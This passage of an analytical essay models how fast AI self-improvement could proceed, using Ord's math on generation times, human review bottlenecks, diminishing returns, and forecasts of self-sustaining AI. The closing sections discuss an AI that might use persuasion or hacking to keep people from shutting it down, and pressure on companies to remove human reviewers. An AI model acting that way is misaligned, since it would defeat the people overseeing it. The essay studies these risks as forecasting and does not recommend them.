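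The objection may therefore have more bearing on how far an explosion could go than on how fast it would start. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists several ceilings at which a self-improving system might level off, including the limit of its training data, which leave out much that people never put into words. If that ceiling is below vastly superhuman ability, an isolated AI can't have a fast takeoff. If it is well above, the AI could become vastly superhuman before isolation held it back.

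### When the measure goes stale

A self-improving AI needs a way to measure whether it has become more capable. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) quotes a critic, Cindy Wu, who objects that a metric has to be defined before an AI can improve on it. She thinks turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game is most of the work of building a general AI.

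Suppose a loop tries 100 changes in each round and keeps the one with the best test score. If the effects of the changes follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. How much the ability that matters improves depends on how closely the score tracks it. With a correlation of 0.8, the ability improves by 2 standard deviations. If the test becomes outdated and the correlation falls to 0.1, the ability improves by only 0.25. The score rises by 2.5 either way, so someone watching only the scores couldn't tell that the correlation had fallen. If the correlation reaches zero, the ability stops improving, and if it becomes negative, each round makes the ability worse.

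A score can even become infinite when a system has only perfected one kind of task. Ord gives the example of how long a system can work before it makes a mistake. A system that succeeds at 99% of its tasks fails about once in 100. At 99.9% it fails once in 1,000, and at 100% it never fails, so the measure is infinite. METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, works in a similar way. Ord notes that a model with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

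Patel replies to Wu that AI research has several hard-to-game measures of general progress. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text left out of its training data, how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argues that improvements tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models now help in many other fields.

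These measures could take an isolated AI a long way, but they depend on text, games and problems that people created, and each game is new to a system only once. The AI could invent more games, but they would tend to test whatever it already treated as worth testing. Patel's examples of improvements that spread also leave out the failures. Researchers have tried many ideas that raised one score and helped with nothing else, and it was people who noticed which ideas were more useful.

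Results from the startup Recursive show what such a loop does well today. According to Clark in *Import AI 462*, its automated research system set records on two tests of training small language models and one of speeding up code for AI chips. The company says its results come especially from goals that are well defined, measurable and quick to evaluate.

An AI seeking power would have less trouble with stale measures, because real-world results would keep its measures up to date. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and a trading strategy makes or loses money. But an AI that receives these results is no longer isolated. Stale measures are therefore a serious problem for a sealed AI and a much smaller one for an AI with an internet connection, customers and rivals. Most scenarios of a dangerous takeoff involve the second kind.

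### How short a generation can get

If the measure is good enough, the speed of a takeoff depends on how much each generation of AI adds and how long that generation takes to make. Most models of an intelligence explosion leave out the time. In the toy model of Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment, intelligence grows continuously, and with *p* = 2, starting from 1, it reaches infinity at *t* = 1. But AI developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next.

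Ord's model includes these steps. Let *A*ₙ be the system's ability after *n* generations, and suppose that each generation adds the square of the current ability:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *A*ₙ².

Starting from 1, ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. If each generation takes one unit of time, ability at *t* = 1 is 2 instead of infinity. It keeps growing extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

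A graph that shoots up to infinity at a particular date has what mathematicians call a vertical asymptote. Ord proves that ability can have one only if two conditions are both met. Write *T*ₙ for the "generation time", which is how long the *n*th generation takes:

1. The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … must be finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
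2. The gains in ability must add up to more than any fixed amount.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. The total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24,

so infinitely many generations fit into 24 months. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion with this kind of halving in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay.

Generations can keep getting shorter without producing a vertical asymptote. If the *n*th generation takes 12/*n* months, the first five take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and the length shrinks towards zero. But ten generations take about 35 months in total, a hundred take 62 and a thousand take 90. Because the total has no upper limit, there is no vertical asymptote, however much each generation adds.

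The second condition is easier to meet. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also add up to a total with no limit, so even shrinking gains can produce an asymptote if each generation takes half as long as the one before. No finite gains can produce an asymptote if generations can't get shorter than some fixed time.

Ord doesn't expect any real system to reach infinity, and he doubts that anyone in the field does. The mathematics is useful because it shows that the most explosive growth comes from generations getting shorter. He thinks they will probably reach a minimum length. Rewriting the program around a model can take seconds, improving the model's main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops also change the least. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrote its agents' code but left the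 model unchanged.

If each generation multiplied ability by the same factor, Ord would expect growth to speed up while AI was shortening the generations, then settle at a very high but steady percentage rate, and finally slow down as the system approached some ceiling.

### When people are the slow part

People could set the floor. Take the generations that halve in length, and add one month of human review to each:

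| Generations completed | Months without review | Months with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 | about 23 | about 28 |
| 10 | just under 24 | about 34 |
| 20 | just under 24 | about 44 |

By the tenth generation the machines need only about 17 hours, but the review still takes a month. Every later generation takes about a month too, no matter how fast the machines become.

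The reviews remove the vertical asymptote, but they may not prevent a fast takeoff. With monthly reviews and one generation per review, the system's ability would grow 4,096-fold in a year if each generation doubled it, and about threefold if each added 10%. The reviews would keep the pace manageable only if the gains were modest or the reviewers could refuse to approve the next model.

People may also do part of the work within each generation. Suppose they do a share *h* of it, measured by the time it used to take, and machines do the rest *s* times as fast as before. If the two parts can't overlap, the whole runs faster by a factor of

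1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If people still do 5% of the work and machines do the rest 100 times as fast, the whole process runs about 17 times as fast. Even infinitely fast machines would make it only 20 times as fast.

This limit holds only while people keep their 5% share. Making the machines ten times faster again would raise the overall speed-up from about 17 to just under 20, but cutting the human share to 1% would raise it to about 50. A company therefore gains more from removing people as the machines get faster.

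The reviews might get shorter in the same way. If they took a month, then half a month, then a quarter, they would take two months in total, and infinitely many generations would fit into 26 months. If they took a month, then half a month, then a third and so on, their total would be infinite, so there would be no asymptote. But the first hundred reviews would take just over five months in all, so they wouldn't slow the takeoff much.

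Reviews could also get longer, because a more capable model is harder to check. Rodriguez fears they would get shorter, because each model would arrive sooner than the last and there would be less time to check it before it helped build the next one. The company would then decide how long people spend on reviews.

The vacuum objection matters most for a fast takeoff because it bears on whether competing companies will keep their human researchers. If progress depends on human judgement, a company that removes its researchers will slow itself down, so competition will give it a reason to keep them. But if people mainly make the process safer, competition will give companies a reason to remove them.

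Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. Ord gives the example of research that runs ten times as fast, so each year brings a decade of progress without the extra time society would normally have to adapt. A company where people do 5% of the work, running at 17 times its old speed, would make 17 years of progress in one.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

These examples assume that each generation achieves its gain, although improvements usually get harder to find. Economists have a standard way to model this. Let *A* be how efficiently AI uses computing power and *C* the amount of computing power, so that the AI workforce is *CA*. Then

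d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)^λ *A*^(1−β).

Here δ is a constant for how productive the workers are, and λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

With a fixed number of chips, every doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, growth becomes about 15% faster with each doubling. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, it becomes about 29% slower. The loop speeds up only if λ is larger than β, and nobody knows either number well. Ord adds that this is a model of an explosion in labour. The AI workforce gets larger, but its members don't become more intelligent, so the model may understate what could happen. It could also overstate it if a larger workforce lacks the judgement to use its labour well.

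The futurist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point but doubts that this will lead to a runaway explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than in the year so far. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting benchmark scores into task lengths, Naam would have expected a length of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. He also notes that Anthropic's data on its own research showed no tasks that AI had completed entirely by itself.

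OpenAI's tasks differ from the benchmark's, as Naam acknowledges, so the gap may partly reflect harder or vaguer assignments. His figures also end in July, when researchers' use of AI was changing quickly. Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of users among OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Spending is a poor measure of results, but the increase suggests that a seven-month average could soon be out of date.

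Naam wrote before METR's November study, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and he doesn't seem to have published a response. He had recommended Tom Cunningham's guide to the many meanings of recursive self-improvement. Cunningham is the first author of the November study, according to the reference list in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. METR is more worried than Naam about what comes next. In the conclusions that thezvi quotes, it reports no strong diminishing returns so far and sees a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration.

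The study doesn't refute Naam's estimate. Anthropic's researchers were still directing the work, and a tool that makes people twice as fast doesn't necessarily make its own successor any easier to build. But if returns were falling steeply, we would expect some sign of it at a company working twice as fast as before. METR found none, which is evidence against a very weak loop, though outsiders can't see most of what METR based its judgement on.

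Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the study as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. This seems right, because the first conclusion depends on how much AI helps now, while the second depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord's model gives a reason to be careful with such extrapolations. If monthly growth were 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), which has no asymptote, though the first few months might look like the approach to one. As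 with the toy model of returns on reinvestment, we can't tell from early measurements which kind of growth is under way.

Patel has become one of the most prominent people to expect a fast takeoff. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects them to make so much progress in a year that AIs will match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

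The successes in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. He agrees with Ord that current systems show very little ability to ask powerful questions, but replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research is like the part of mathematics where machines do best, because great persistence and wide reading can turn up many improvements that people have missed.

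He also has some evidence against a shortage of expert knowledge. In a study he funded, the student Jerry Han compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage in which models learn from huge amounts of text. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial text, which doesn't require experts in other fields. The study is weaker evidence about the later stages, where companies like Trajectory Labs struggle to find experts who can design good tasks.

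Patel's forecast depends on how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues said they didn't know. The larger that share is, the longer people could remain necessary.

Other forecasters disagree less than their reputations suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, the more sceptical of his two guests, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50%. Both think the danger is serious enough to need a plan now.

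### Chips, power and robots

An AI that no longer needed human ideas would still need human labour to supply its power and replace its chips. This wouldn't necessarily prevent a takeoff, because software can improve without new hardware. Ten doublings in software efficiency would let the same chips do the work of about a thousand times as many. If those doublings came within a few months, the AI could become far more capable before it needed any new factories.

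Doing without people altogether is a much harder goal. In an *Asterisk* magazine interview described by Clark, Cotra defines self-sustaining AI as AI that has factories, mines and robots and can keep expanding its own population without human labour. She thinks this could happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

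Like Reed, Lee stresses how much of what chipmakers know isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra gives two answers. Companies will already have trained AI on much of that knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and a very capable AI might work out the rest by reading and experimenting efficiently. The first answer depends on people cooperating before the AI becomes independent, and the second on the AI having access to the factories, where failed experiments can waste a lot of time and material.

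Clark thinks progress towards self-sustaining AI is worth measuring because it shows how much bargaining power people have left. Until AI can sustain itself, an AI that destroyed or disabled its human workforce would cut off its own supplies. People could in principle stop a software takeoff by turning off the power, but they would have to notice it in time and agree to act. An AI that was good at persuasion or hacking might stop them long before it could run a chip factory.

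Both forecasters would look to robots for early evidence. Cotra wants to see how quickly robotic hands improve and how fast companies are building humanoid robots. Lee would also watch what the robots cost and how easily they can be repaired.
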